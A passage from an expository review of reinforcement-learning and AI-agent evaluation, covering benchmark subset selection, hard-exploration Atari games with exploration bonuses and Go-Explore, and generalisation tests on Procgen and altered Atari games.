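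Ndzomga studied eight benchmark suites for such agents. A new agent can differ from earlier ones in its language model or in its *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a view of the environment. He therefore chose tasks using some of the agents and tested those tasks on the others. He ran separate tests in which he left out one agent at a time, left out every agent with a particular harness, or predicted each agent's results from those of agents submitted before it.

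One method, which closely resembled Atari-5, started with no tasks and repeatedly added the one that most improved the prediction of the full score. He measured agreement between rankings with Spearman's ρ, which also runs from −1 to 1 but is usually higher than Kendall's τ. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had 101 agents and 89 tasks, the fitted subsets reached 0.99. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing suite with 22 agents and 300 tasks, they averaged 0.61, with a low of 0.56. Random subsets of the same size did better, averaging 0.81. With so few agents and so many tasks, some tasks will match the past agents' overall ranking by coincidence, and the match disappears with new agents.

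A simpler rule worked better. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of past attempts had solved. A standard measure of how well a task separates agents is p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. This is 0.25 when half succeed, 0.09 when a tenth do, and zero when all or none do. On seven of the eight suites, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and the ranking on the remaining tasks had a correlation of 0.87 or above with the full ranking. The rule was unsuitable for the eighth suite, SciCode, where only four of 65 tasks fell within the range.

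This is selection on the outcome, and Ndzomga attributes its success mainly to removing the hardest tasks, which most agents fail and which add more noise than information. The drawback is the same as with hard-exploration games in Atari-5. A new agent that is the first to solve one of the removed tasks gets no credit for it. Ndzomga advises against using the shortened test for claims about absolute capability and recommends a full evaluation after a large jump in capability.

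Predicted scores were less robust than predicted rankings. Averaged over the selection methods, the rank correlation fell only from 0.91 when single agents were left out to 0.87 when a whole harness was left out, while R² for the scores fell from 0.74 to 0.50. This makes sense if a new harness raises most agents' scores by a similar amount, because the order then stays the same but a formula fitted with the old harness predicts the wrong scores.

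*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of predicting a full score from a subset on 19 language-model benchmarks. Taking a random sample and fitting a regression beat most of the more elaborate methods. All of the methods relied on new models resembling old ones, and accuracy dropped markedly for models stronger than those used in the fitting. Researchers most want quick estimates for these stronger models because their abilities are not yet known.

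How a group tests its subset therefore matters a lot. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which selects tasks for agents that operate a computer, leaves out one agent at a time. This is a fairly mild test if the omitted agent is closely related to any of the others. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) separates models by date, using the older ones to choose benchmarks and then predicting the newer ones' scores. One method appeared to lead in this test, but its lead disappeared when the researchers measured errors against the new models' average. Part of its apparent accuracy had come from following an overall shift in scores, which doesn't show which of the new models is better.

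In some suites, the choice of tasks barely affects the ranking. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) proposes a short test of 40 tasks, five from each of eight categories. The short test's ranking of 24 systems agreed closely with the full test's (τ = 0.95), and almost any balanced set of that size kept most of the order. Rankings on SuperGLUE were much less stable, probably because the subsets had only four tasks and the models' scores were closer together. Stability in one suite is therefore poor evidence of stability in another, so the calculation is worth repeating for each.

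### Choosing games while the evaluation is running

All of these methods fix the set of tasks before testing a new agent. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) instead let an algorithm choose tasks during the evaluation. In each round, it picks a game and two agents, receives one score for each agent, and updates its ranking.

One simulation of this used published results on 57 Atari games for eight players, including a random player, a human expert and several learning agents. Its correct answer was the ranking with the fewest disagreements, on average, with the 57 single-game rankings. Over 10,000 rounds, a method called Soft Condorcet Optimization put an average of 0.8% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1.1% for Elo, the rating system from chess, and 26% for averaging the scores.

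The comparison somewhat favours Soft Condorcet Optimization, because it minimises a smoothed version of the same kind of disagreement that defines the correct answer. Averaging also counts how much an agent wins by, so it partly measures something different. On artificial data it was among the best methods.

So far, the experiment gives little support for choosing games strategically rather than at random. Soft Condorcet Optimization and Elo both drew their games at random. The better version of Nash averaging, which favours games where the agents score badly, left about 11% of pairs in the wrong order. On 15 of the 57 games, the ranking differs from the overall one on at least eight of the 28 pairs, so a method that concentrates on the wrong games can easily produce a wrong ranking. Lanctot and colleagues note that only a few of their algorithms adapted the choice of tasks.

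Active evaluation would also save less money on Atari than you would expect from the number of rounds. An agent like DQN needs separate training on each game before it can produce a score, and training is the main cost. The savings should be larger for a language-model agent, which can attempt a new task without further training.

### Ranking familiar agents and measuring breadth

A representative subset represents only the suite it was drawn from. *ARLBench* (Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues, 2024) applied the Atari-5 method to a pool of 21 environments that included simulated robots, simple control problems and exploration puzzles. For PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, five environments were enough to rank hyperparameter settings almost as the full pool did, with a correlation of 0.95. But Becktepe and colleagues had picked the pool by hand, and its only Atari games were the five in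 Atari-5. The correlation measures agreement only with that pool, so it cannot correct for anything the pool left out.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much a ranking on some tasks reveals about performance on other kinds of task. They analysed results from nine benchmark suites for language-model agents, including several that Ndzomga used. Leaving aside the effects of harnesses, their measure of reliability has this form:

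reliability = M / (M + B/b + T/(b × t))

M is the variance from differences between models that persist everywhere, B is the variance from advantages specific to particular suites, and T is the variance tied to individual tasks. The test uses b suites with t tasks each. Adding tasks to one suite reduces only the contribution from T, while B/b shrinks only when suites are added. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine suites would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

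Within a single suite, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the rankings of underlying models by at most about 0.10, because most of the remaining uncertainty came from having tested only a few harnesses. In Online Mind2Web, an extreme case, reliability would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153. Ndzomga's 30–70% rule reproduced that suite's ranking of complete agents with an average correlation of 0.92. The shorter test was therefore a good substitute for the full one, but neither is much help in predicting which model would do better with a different harness.

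If a modified version of Rainbow improves on the original's Atari-5 score by well over the usual error, that is good evidence that it would also have a higher median on the 57 games, because the agent is similar to those in the original data and the regression predicts that median. The score is poor evidence that the agent can handle a wide variety of games, since an agent that has learned several hard-exploration games could get the same score as one that scores zero on all of them. A claim of breadth therefore requires running those games too.

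## Hard-exploration games: what success at Montezuma's Revenge showed

Researchers who wanted agents to cope with rare rewards focused on a few hard-exploration games, especially Montezuma's Revenge. The game later became a criterion in forecasts of AI progress. Before 2016, most published agents scored close to zero on it, and by 2020 one averaged 1.7 million points. However, the exploration methods behind the early gains did little to improve a strong agent's performance on other hard games, and the highest scores depended on help during training that is not available in many environments.

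### Why random play finds so little

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent moves through levels of 24 rooms, each with its own traps. To leave the first room, it must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and then go back to open one of two doors. It scores nothing until it reaches the key.

Most agents of the time explored with a rule called ε-greedy. The agent usually takes the action it currently rates highest, but a small fraction ε of the time it picks one at random. This is enough in Breakout, where random paddle movements sometimes hit the ball and the agent can build on those hits. In Montezuma's Revenge, random actions give the agent almost nothing to build on. If reaching the key took 20 decisions and random play got each one right half the time, it would succeed about once in a million attempts, and with ten more decisions, about once in a billion.

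*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random agent in Montezuma's Revenge finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and escapes the first room once every few million. An agent that trains for 200 million frames and acts on every fourth frame takes 50 million steps, so even random play would probably reach the key a hundred times or more. Learning from so few successes is harder, especially since later rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. The paper also reports that several agents without any special exploration method reliably reached about 2,500 points, so a very low score on this game is not necessarily a failure of exploration.

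### How seven games came to be called hard

In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues sorted 53 Atari games by how difficult they are to explore. They counted a game as easy if a simple method like ε-greedy was enough to reach a high score, and as hard otherwise. They divided the hard games by how often they give rewards. In this "rough taxonomy", 36 games are easy, ten are hard but give frequent rewards, such as Ms. Pac-Man and Q\*bert, and seven are hard and give rare rewards: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture.

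The list of hard-exploration games is selected on the outcome, since a game's place on it depends on how a particular kind of agent performed. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) note in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* that these games were given the label because DQN with ε-greedy could not play them well. A stronger agent could make the list out of date without exploring any better.

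Freeway was a doubtful hard-exploration game from the start, because its difficulty depended on the agent. In the 2016 paper's results, DQN without any special exploration averaged 30.6 points, about the same as the human average of 30 listed in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020). A3C scored zero in the same comparison.

### Rewarding the agent for novelty

An *exploration bonus* is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agent trains on the sum

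r = r_game + β × r_novelty

where r_game is the game's own reward, r_novelty measures how unfamiliar the current screen is, and β is a hyperparameter that sets how much novelty counts. The bonus gives the agent something to learn from before it has scored any points, and it shrinks as places become familiar.

The obvious way to measure novelty is to count visits, but an Atari screen rarely repeats exactly, so nearly every count would be zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*, which also credits similar screens. A statistical model gives each screen a probability based on what the agent has seen so far. Call this probability ρ, and call it ρ′ after the model has seen the same screen once more. If the model were simply counting, with N sightings among n screens, then ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives the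 pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

The bonus is β/√N, where N is the screen's pseudo-count and β is a constant. Suppose the model's probability for a screen rises from 2% to 3% after one more sighting. The pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01, or about 1.9, and the bonus is about 0.72β. If the probability rises only from 2% to 2.01%, the model has barely changed, so the screen must already have been familiar. The pseudo-count is then about 196 and the bonus about 0.07β.

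Random network distillation (RND) measures novelty with two neural networks. The first has random, fixed weights and turns each screen into a list of arbitrary numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent visits. Neural networks usually predict better on inputs similar to their training data, so a large error suggests a new kind of screen. Burda and colleagues use the squared error as the bonus. Earlier methods predicted the next screen, which can trap an agent in front of anything unpredictable, such as a television showing static. RND avoids this because the first network always gives the same output for the same screen.

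Pseudo-counts and RND both led to large gains on Montezuma's Revenge. After 50 million frames, a DQN agent with pseudo-counts had visited 15 rooms of the first level, while the same agent without them had visited two. Bellemare and colleagues called this "a strong indicator of the usefulness of pseudo-counts for exploration". RND averaged 8,152 points after 1.97 billion frames, above the human average of about 4,750, and occasionally finished the first level.

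Even in these papers, the results on other games were much more mixed. Bellemare and colleagues added a pseudo-count bonus to A3C and trained it on 60 games. The number of games on which it failed to beat random play by at least 50% fell from 15 to 10, but these still included Gravitar, Pitfall!, Solaris and Venture. In a comparison of final scores that also included DQN, A3C had the best score on 26 games without the bonus and on 24 with it. On H.E.R.O., the bonus cut A3C's score from about 32,600 to 15,100.

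Burda and colleagues tested RND on six of the seven games with rare rewards, leaving out Freeway. RND clearly outperformed the same learning algorithm without a bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, Venture and Private Eye. It made little consistent difference on Gravitar and Solaris, and neither version found any positive reward in Pitfall!.

### The same agent with different bonuses

Papers on exploration usually changed several things at once, including the learning algorithm, the amount of training and the exploration bonus, which made it hard to tell what had caused an improvement. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tried to isolate the effect of the bonus. They used Rainbow as the base agent for every method, kept its other hyperparameters fixed and trained it for 200 million frames with sticky actions.

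They compared ε-greedy with four bonuses: pseudo-counts from two different statistical models, RND, and ICM, which rewards errors in predicting the consequences of the agent's actions. They also included NoisyNets, which explores by adding learned noise to the agent's network and needs no bonus. Following the usual practice in exploration research, they tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and then tested it elsewhere. These are the average final scores on the seven games, with the human averages that Ecoffet and colleagues list:

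| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts (CTS model) | RND | ICM | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,796 | 4,753 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 30 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,333 | 3,351 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −6.5 | −1.8 | −35.9 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 19,422 | 26,364 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,684 | 1,470 | 12,326 |
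| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,555 | 1,556 | 1,187 |

The bonuses worked on Montezuma's Revenge, the game used for tuning, where RND scored 6.7 times as much as ε-greedy, though hardly more than the older pseudo-counts. On five of the other six games, Taïga and colleagues found the bonuses no better than ε-greedy, and on Gravitar ε-greedy was clearly ahead. The results on these six games suggest that the bonuses add nothing to this agent, but a reader who saw only the Montezuma's Revenge result would conclude that they had largely solved exploration.

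The averages for individual games are noisy because each comes from only five runs. On Private Eye, the second pseudo-count method led with 26,765 points after 100 million frames but had only 12,211 after 200 million. The gaps between methods on that game are therefore weak evidence that any bonus helps or harms.

On easy games, the bonuses didn't help and sometimes hurt. Taïga and colleagues tested them on the ALE's five original tuning games, four of which are easy to explore. Pseudo-counts with the CTS model did worse than ε-greedy on all of them except Seaquest, while RND and ICM matched ε-greedy but never beat it. A bonus can hurt because the agent no longer trains on the game's score alone, so it may give up points to pursue novelty that never raises its score.

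Across all 60 games, the exploration bonuses helped on a few and hurt about as much on others, with no particular advantage on the hard ones. RND had a higher final score than ε-greedy on 25 games, and pseudo-counts with the CTS model did on 18, though many of the gaps were small. NoisyNets scored higher than ε-greedy on 44, even though it was the weakest method on Montezuma's Revenge apart from ε-greedy. Anyone choosing an exploration method by its score on that one game would have rejected the method that did best across the suite.

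### Was the tuning game to blame?

Tuning on a hard game might favour settings that explore too much in other games. Taïga and colleagues checked this by retuning pseudo-counts and RND on Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Breakout. Scores rose on those games but not on other easy games, and both methods kept their lead on Montezuma's Revenge. Retuning gave RND the same β as before, so its mediocre results elsewhere can't come from a β that suited only Montezuma's Revenge.

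Extending training to one billion frames did not help the bonuses much either. Scores on most of the hard games levelled off or fell, and only RND kept improving on Montezuma's Revenge. This test is less conclusive because the settings came from runs of 200 million frames, and Taïga and colleagues acknowledge that tuning them for the longer runs would probably help.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment tested the bonuses without the techniques originally used with them. The full RND agent estimates future bonuses separately from future game rewards and keeps counting bonuses past the end of a game, so it loses less by dying. The workshop paper notes that such techniques were critical to RND's published performance. The experiment therefore shows how much the bonus alone adds to Rainbow, and a complete agent built around the bonus might do better.

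### Stronger agents as the alternative explanation

Taïga and colleagues suggest that earlier progress on the hard games came largely from stronger base agents. Comparing scores across papers supports this, although the settings were not identical. In the 2016 results, DQN with ε-greedy averaged 55 points on Venture, 43 on Gravitar and 70 on Private Eye. Rainbow, also with ε-greedy, averaged 1,592, 1,999 and 26,039 on the same games. Its Private Eye score was about three times RND's in the 2018 paper, with roughly a tenth of the training.

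Rainbow might make better use of rare successes than DQN because it replays the most informative moments in its memory more often. If the agent finds a reward once by chance, it can learn from that moment many times, so it has less need for a bonus that sends it back to the same place. The conference paper presents this as a possible explanation but includes no experiment with that part of Rainbow removed.

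The explanation works less well for Montezuma's Revenge, where adding the bonuses to the same agent raised the score from 780 to about 5,000. The bonuses may have helped because new rooms in this game contain the keys and treasures that earn points, so an agent that seeks novelty also tends to score. When Burda and colleagues trained RND on the bonus alone, without the game's score, four of five runs in the best setting still reached 6,700 points. In Pitfall!, by contrast, there are only 32 rewards across 255 rooms, and many actions lose points.

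Rewarding novelty has limits even on Montezuma's Revenge. The first level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works only once. The final room lies behind two doors, so the agent must save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, though opening them would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that RND gave too little incentive to save keys and that the agent rarely found this strategy by chance. They conclude that the method handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not coordinated decisions over long periods.

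### Go-Explore and its assumptions

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, took a different approach. They argued that agents with bonuses tend to forget promising places once the novelty there has worn off. Even when an agent tries to go back, its random actions often knock it off course. Go-Explore therefore keeps an archive of the places it has reached and repeats these steps:

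1. It picks a place from the archive, favouring those it has visited less often.
2. It returns there without exploring on the way.
3. It explores from there, for example with 100 random actions.
4. It adds any new places to the archive, and replaces the route to a known place if the new one is shorter or scores higher.

The first version shrank each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and treated screens with identical images as the same place. The archive produces recordings of successful play, but replaying them works only if the game unfolds in exactly the same way. In a second phase, a neural network learns from these recordings, with sticky actions switched on, until it can play reliably from the screen.

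The easiest way to return to a place in the archive is to save the emulator's internal state and reload it, like a saved game. This requires an environment that can be reset to any earlier moment, which a human player or a physical robot can't do. Some versions also received *domain knowledge*. Their archive sorted places by the character's position and room and, in Montezuma's Revenge, by the current level and the keys held. Hand-written code for each game extracted this information from the screen. The 2019 paper states that its claims assume deterministic training is acceptable, as long as the final test includes randomness.

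The 2020 paper removes each aid in turn on two games. These are the average scores in the final tests:

| Aids during training | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|
| Resets and domain knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Resets only | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Domain knowledge only | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |

With either aid alone, the agent beat the human average on both games, though in Pitfall! the version with only resets beat it by just 8%. Without resets, the agent had to learn to find its own way back, which is a much more realistic test. But the main results include no version that lacks both aids, so they don't show how the method performs when an agent gets only the screen, the score and ordinary play. The agent had both aids when it scored 1.7 million, which exceeds the human world record of 1.2 million.

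The broader claim that Go-Explore solves every previously unsolved Atari game also depends on how Ecoffet and colleagues chose the games. They trained final networks on 11 games, from the hard-exploration set and from games where the best earlier agents scored below human level. With resets but no domain knowledge, Go-Explore beat the average human score on all 11. For the other 44 games, they ran only the first phase and relied on other researchers' results to show that algorithms could already play them well. The first phase found routes with superhuman scores on all 55 games, but finding a route does not produce an agent that can handle sticky actions.

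This was a sensible way to save computing time, since each final network needed a lot of it. For most games, the second phase took 10 billion frames and used recordings from ten first-phase runs of 2 billion frames each. The total was roughly 30 billion frames, or 150 times what Rainbow received in the bonus comparison. Agent57, a DeepMind agent from the same year, passed the human benchmark on all 57 games under easier, mostly deterministic conditions.

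### Why hard games still belong in the test

These games are worth testing separately because a median over the whole suite can hide failure on all seven. Many practical tasks are also closer to Montezuma's Revenge than to Breakout, because it is easier to say when a job is finished than to reward every useful step towards it. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a household robot fetching coffee. A robot rewarded only for reaching the coffee machine is very unlikely to get there by chance, but rewarding it for getting closer may lead it into a dead end.

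Another test of this ability, outside Atari, used a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and earned a reward only for doing so. A standard learning algorithm found no reward in a billion frames, and adding an exploration bonus did not help. Go-Explore succeeded in 99% of 200 runs. Go-Explore again had resets and domain knowledge, but the algorithm with the bonus had the same domain knowledge, so domain knowledge cannot explain the difference between them.

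This supports testing hard exploration as an ability, but not using Montezuma's Revenge alone to measure it. The full set of seven games is a better measure, although some of them have become too easy. In the tests with Rainbow, every method beat the human average on Freeway and Venture. But DreamerV3 scored zero on Freeway in the Atari 100k test, which suggests that the game can still be hard on a small training budget.

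Recent Atari papers often include few of these games. The 26 games of Atari 100k, which *JEDI* and *NASDAQ* both used in 2026, include only two, Freeway and Private Eye. The 12 games that Panahi and colleagues chose in the same year include none. Good results on either selection are therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle hard exploration.

A fair test of an exploration method would compare the same agent with and without it, using the same amount of training. Researchers would tune the method on some hard games and report results on the others, perhaps leaving out each of the seven hard games in turn. They would also include easy games to check whether the extra exploration lowers scores there. They could choose the hard games by how rarely random play finds a reward, which doesn't depend on how well any learning agent has done. If a method uses resets or domain knowledge, they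 would also need to test it without either, because a claim of generality covers many environments that provide neither.

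## Testing on unseen levels: Procgen and altered Atari games

In most Atari research, an agent trains and is tested on the same game, with the same rooms, enemies and rules. It can score equally high whether it has learned skills that would also work elsewhere or only responses that fit the screens it has seen.

Researchers use "generalisation" in two senses. It can describe a trained agent that plays new levels of its game without further training, or a learning method that produces good agents for many games by training a separate one for each. The target population is all the levels of one game for an agent and a set of games for a method. DQN's results on 49 games were evidence about the learning method.

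### CoinRun and the gap between training and test levels

*Procedural generation*, in which a program builds each level from random numbers, gives researchers a nearly endless supply of new levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues used it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to generate levels for CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The coin is the only reward. The program uses a number called a seed to choose a difficulty from 1 to 3, then the length and height of the sections and the frequency of obstacles. There are about 4.3 billion seeds, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others.

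Training and test levels come from the same random process, so neither set is harder on average. The difference between the agent's scores on the two sets, called the *generalisation gap*, therefore measures how much the agent relies on the levels it trained on.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and also on an unlimited supply, from which an agent met about two million. All of them used PPO and trained for 256 million steps. Some had the small network from the DQN paper and others a deeper one from a later agent called IMPALA. These are the percentages of levels they solved, averaged over five runs:

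| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, the agents with the small and deeper networks both solved nearly all the levels they had practised but failed on a third of the new ones. The gap in success rate between practised and new levels shrank to less than two percentage points at 4,000 training levels for the deeper network and at 16,000 for the small one.

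The number of training levels also affects how the two networks compare. On new levels, they are equal after training on 100 levels, but the deeper one leads by 10 points after training on 500, 18 after 4,000 and 8 with unlimited levels. A researcher who trained on 500 levels and tested on the same ones would have seen a lead of only about one point.

Testing on the training levels can also hide the value of other techniques, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one detail. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning researchers seldom used such techniques because they bring no visible benefit when the training and test levels are the same. On CoinRun, dropout and several similar techniques narrowed the gap between training and test performance.

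The number of levels needed varies by game. In a maze game that the same group built, agents with the deeper network and added memory had a gap of 24 points after training on 1,000 mazes and 15 points after 8,000. The gap fell below one point only at 64,000 mazes.

### From one game to sixteen

CoinRun can show whether an agent copes with new levels, but not whether a method works on other games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games that each have their own level generator. It includes CoinRun, mazes, shooters and a game modelled on Ms. Pac-Man. A separate agent trains on each game, so the suite can test both how well each agent handles new levels and how well the method works across games.

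The Procgen paper trained PPO agents, each for 200 million steps, on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between scores on training levels and unseen levels took up to 10,000 training levels. In some games the gap was small only because the agent also did badly on its training levels, so the gap is hard to interpret without both scores.

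Training on that many levels takes a lot of compute, so the recommended test uses 500 training levels, close to where agents begin to generalise. The size of the gap between training and test scores in a typical Procgen paper therefore partly reflects this choice. The same method would look worse with 100 levels and probably much better with 10,000.

Another experiment imitated the usual Atari setup. Agents trained on one fixed sequence of levels, advancing when they completed a level and returning to the first when they failed. In most games they became competent at the first several levels. When Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the sequence, they found that the agents had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

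Cobbe and colleagues rescale each game's scores before averaging them, so that 0 is what an agent can achieve without seeing the screen and 1 is roughly the best possible score. In CoinRun, an agent can earn 5 points out of 10 without seeing the screen, so an agent that earns 8 points gets a rescaled score of (8 − 5) / (10 − 5), or 0.6.

The suite also revealed limits in methods that had worked on Atari. The small network from the DQN paper learned almost nothing when trained on the full range of levels. Rainbow learned nothing useful with its default hyperparameters, and even after changes to its training it was much less consistent than PPO. PPO tuned for Procgen, however, also scored competitively on Atari, which is better evidence of a general method than a good result on either suite alone.

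Researchers can still tune a method to the 16 games, even if every test level is new. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes how the organisers of a 2020 competition addressed this by building four more games for the evaluation. This repeats the ALE's old split between tuning and test games, with new levels added. Four games are still a small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from a large population, their average score would typically differ from the population's average by half the standard deviation across games.

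### What random levels leave fixed

Drawing levels at random means that no one selects the levels within each game, but people still chose the games. One team at OpenAI designed all 16 Procgen games in a similar style, with the same 15 actions and small colour images in the same format. Success mostly depends on recognising important objects and reacting to them.

Procgen's designers also took agents' scores into account, setting the difficulty so that standard agents would make significant progress within 200 million steps. They aimed for games that needed little memory and no special exploration method. Selecting games this way is reasonable for a benchmark, but it means that a high Procgen average is weak evidence about games that need memory or hard exploration.

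Several Procgen games have versions that require memory. To test exploration, the designers picked one difficult level in each of eight games, including CoinRun, and PPO scored zero on all eight after 200 million steps. PPO learns CoinRun well when it trains on varied levels, probably because the easy ones provide early rewards. Whether CoinRun counts as a hard-exploration game therefore depends on the training levels. The standard test of generalisation doesn't use the memory or exploration settings, so an author can follow it exactly without reporting on either ability.

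Procgen also has an easy mode for groups with less computing power, with a recommended 200 training levels and 25 million steps. Running all 16 games once takes a total of about 48 hours on a graphics processor in easy mode and 384 in hard mode. The rescaling uses different limits for the two modes, so a score of 0.6 in easy mode isn't equivalent to 0.6 in hard mode.

### Papers that use part of the suite

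Easy mode, which was meant to save computing time, has in effect become a standard. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers all 16 games but uses the settings recommended for easy mode, training on the first 200 levels of each, and cites "common practice and the recommended settings" as the reason. This makes its results comparable with those of other papers.

Other papers use only CoinRun to test generalisation to new levels. *Active Reinforcement Learning over MDPs* (2021) describes CoinRun as one of the most widely used simulators for this purpose and randomly splits 1,000 levels into 400 for training and 600 for testing. Testing on 600 levels is enough to measure a success rate with a standard error of at most about two percentage points, but it provides no evidence about the other 15 Procgen games.

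*Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) also uses CoinRun, chosen for "its simplicity and sufficient level diversity", and reports separate experiments on Atari games. Its agents train on 500 levels and are then tested on harder ones. This is more demanding than the usual test, but a lower score on the harder levels could come from their difficulty as well as their novelty. To separate the two, the researchers would need to compare the agents with one trained on the hard levels.

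It is sensible to choose CoinRun because it is familiar and simple, but doing so also means testing agents on a game they are known to learn. Its designers made it easy enough for existing algorithms to reach near-optimal play, given enough levels and training. The choice of game can also change which method looks better. PPO was more consistent than Rainbow across Procgen, but Rainbow was significantly better in several games, and a study of only those games would have found Rainbow the better method.

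### Small changes to familiar Atari games

Atari games have no level generator, but researchers can alter them. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced a tool that changes values in the console's memory while a game runs. It can make all the cars in Freeway the same colour, for example, or slow down the opponent in Pong.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) used an expanded version with more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Most of the variations make the game simpler, so a person should do at least as well on those, whereas a harder game would lower almost anyone's score.

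Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues found that standard model-free agents, which learn to act without building a model of the game, often did worse on the simpler versions. Some agents could not cross a road with no moving cars, or catch the ball in Pong against a weaker opponent. One likely explanation for the Pong result is that the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can learn to watch the paddle instead.

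Such failures are good evidence that an agent can depend on details a person would ignore, but weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the observed failure rate depends on which variations somebody chose to test. There are more than 224 to choose from, and a set picked for its dramatic failures would make agents look more fragile than a random draw would.

Later work found the same weakness in agents trained on rebuilt versions of the games. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, trained PPO agents on 15 games and tested them on modified versions without further training. Scores fell on most of the modifications, including some that made the game easier or only replaced the graphics. The researchers chose the 15 games by hand to cover six categories, leaving out board and gambling games.

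How fragile an agent looks also depends heavily on the kind of change. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, compared a PPO agent that sees the screen with agents that receive a list of objects and their positions. Some of these lists gave positions on the screen, and others gave positions relative to an important object, usually the player's character. The agents faced HackAtari variations and, separately, a test that shifted the whole picture slightly without cutting off any of the game. Each test used ten games, though not the same ten. These are the shares of their original performance that the agents lost:

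| Agent | HackAtari variations | Shifted picture |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, sees the screen | 7% | 88% |
| Simple network, screen positions | 62% | 44% |
| Transformer, screen positions | 30% | 50% |
| Simple network, relative positions | 7% | 5% |
| Transformer, relative positions | 4% | about 1% |

The PPO agent looks robust in one column but very weak in the other. The last two agents were almost certain to pass the shift test, because moving the whole picture doesn't change relative positions.

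The small losses on HackAtari also depend on how Derstroff and colleagues measured them. They calculated the share of performance that an agent kept as

(score on the variation − lowest possible score) / (original score − lowest possible score)

In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an agent that drops from 21 to an even match at 0 keeps 50% by this measure. The average is also an interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores, so complete failure in one or two of the ten games could barely affect it. The 7% loss is therefore compatible with large drops on individual variations, like those in the 2025 study.

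### Is it fair to test an agent on a game it never trained on?

Training on one fixed version of Pong doesn't reward an agent for learning anything that matters only in other versions. If the opponent's paddle always follows the ball, watching the paddle is a good strategy. Castro points out that most reinforcement learning research aims to produce methods that will be useful on other problems, not superhuman video game players. On this view, the fair test is to train a new agent on the altered game. In the original HackAtari experiments, both PPO and another algorithm, C51, could learn altered versions of Boxing, Freeway and Pong when trained on them. The failures of trained agents therefore don't rule out that one method can learn many games.

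The results on altered Atari games count against reading a high score as a sign that the agent understands the game as a person does. A person trying a variation for the first time would already know a great deal about roads, balls and other games, while the agents had learned everything from a single game. Any comparison with people therefore reflects this prior knowledge as well as any difference in how people and agents learn.

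The objection to these tests is strongest when a change affects the goal. JAXtari lets researchers turn a bonus into a penalty, or punish the agent for throwing a punch. An agent tested without further training cannot find out that the scoring rules have changed, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications change the objective or the best strategy, and recommend reporting changes to graphics, game dynamics and rewards separately. The objection is much weaker for a change of colour, especially if someone plans to use the agent where appearances vary.

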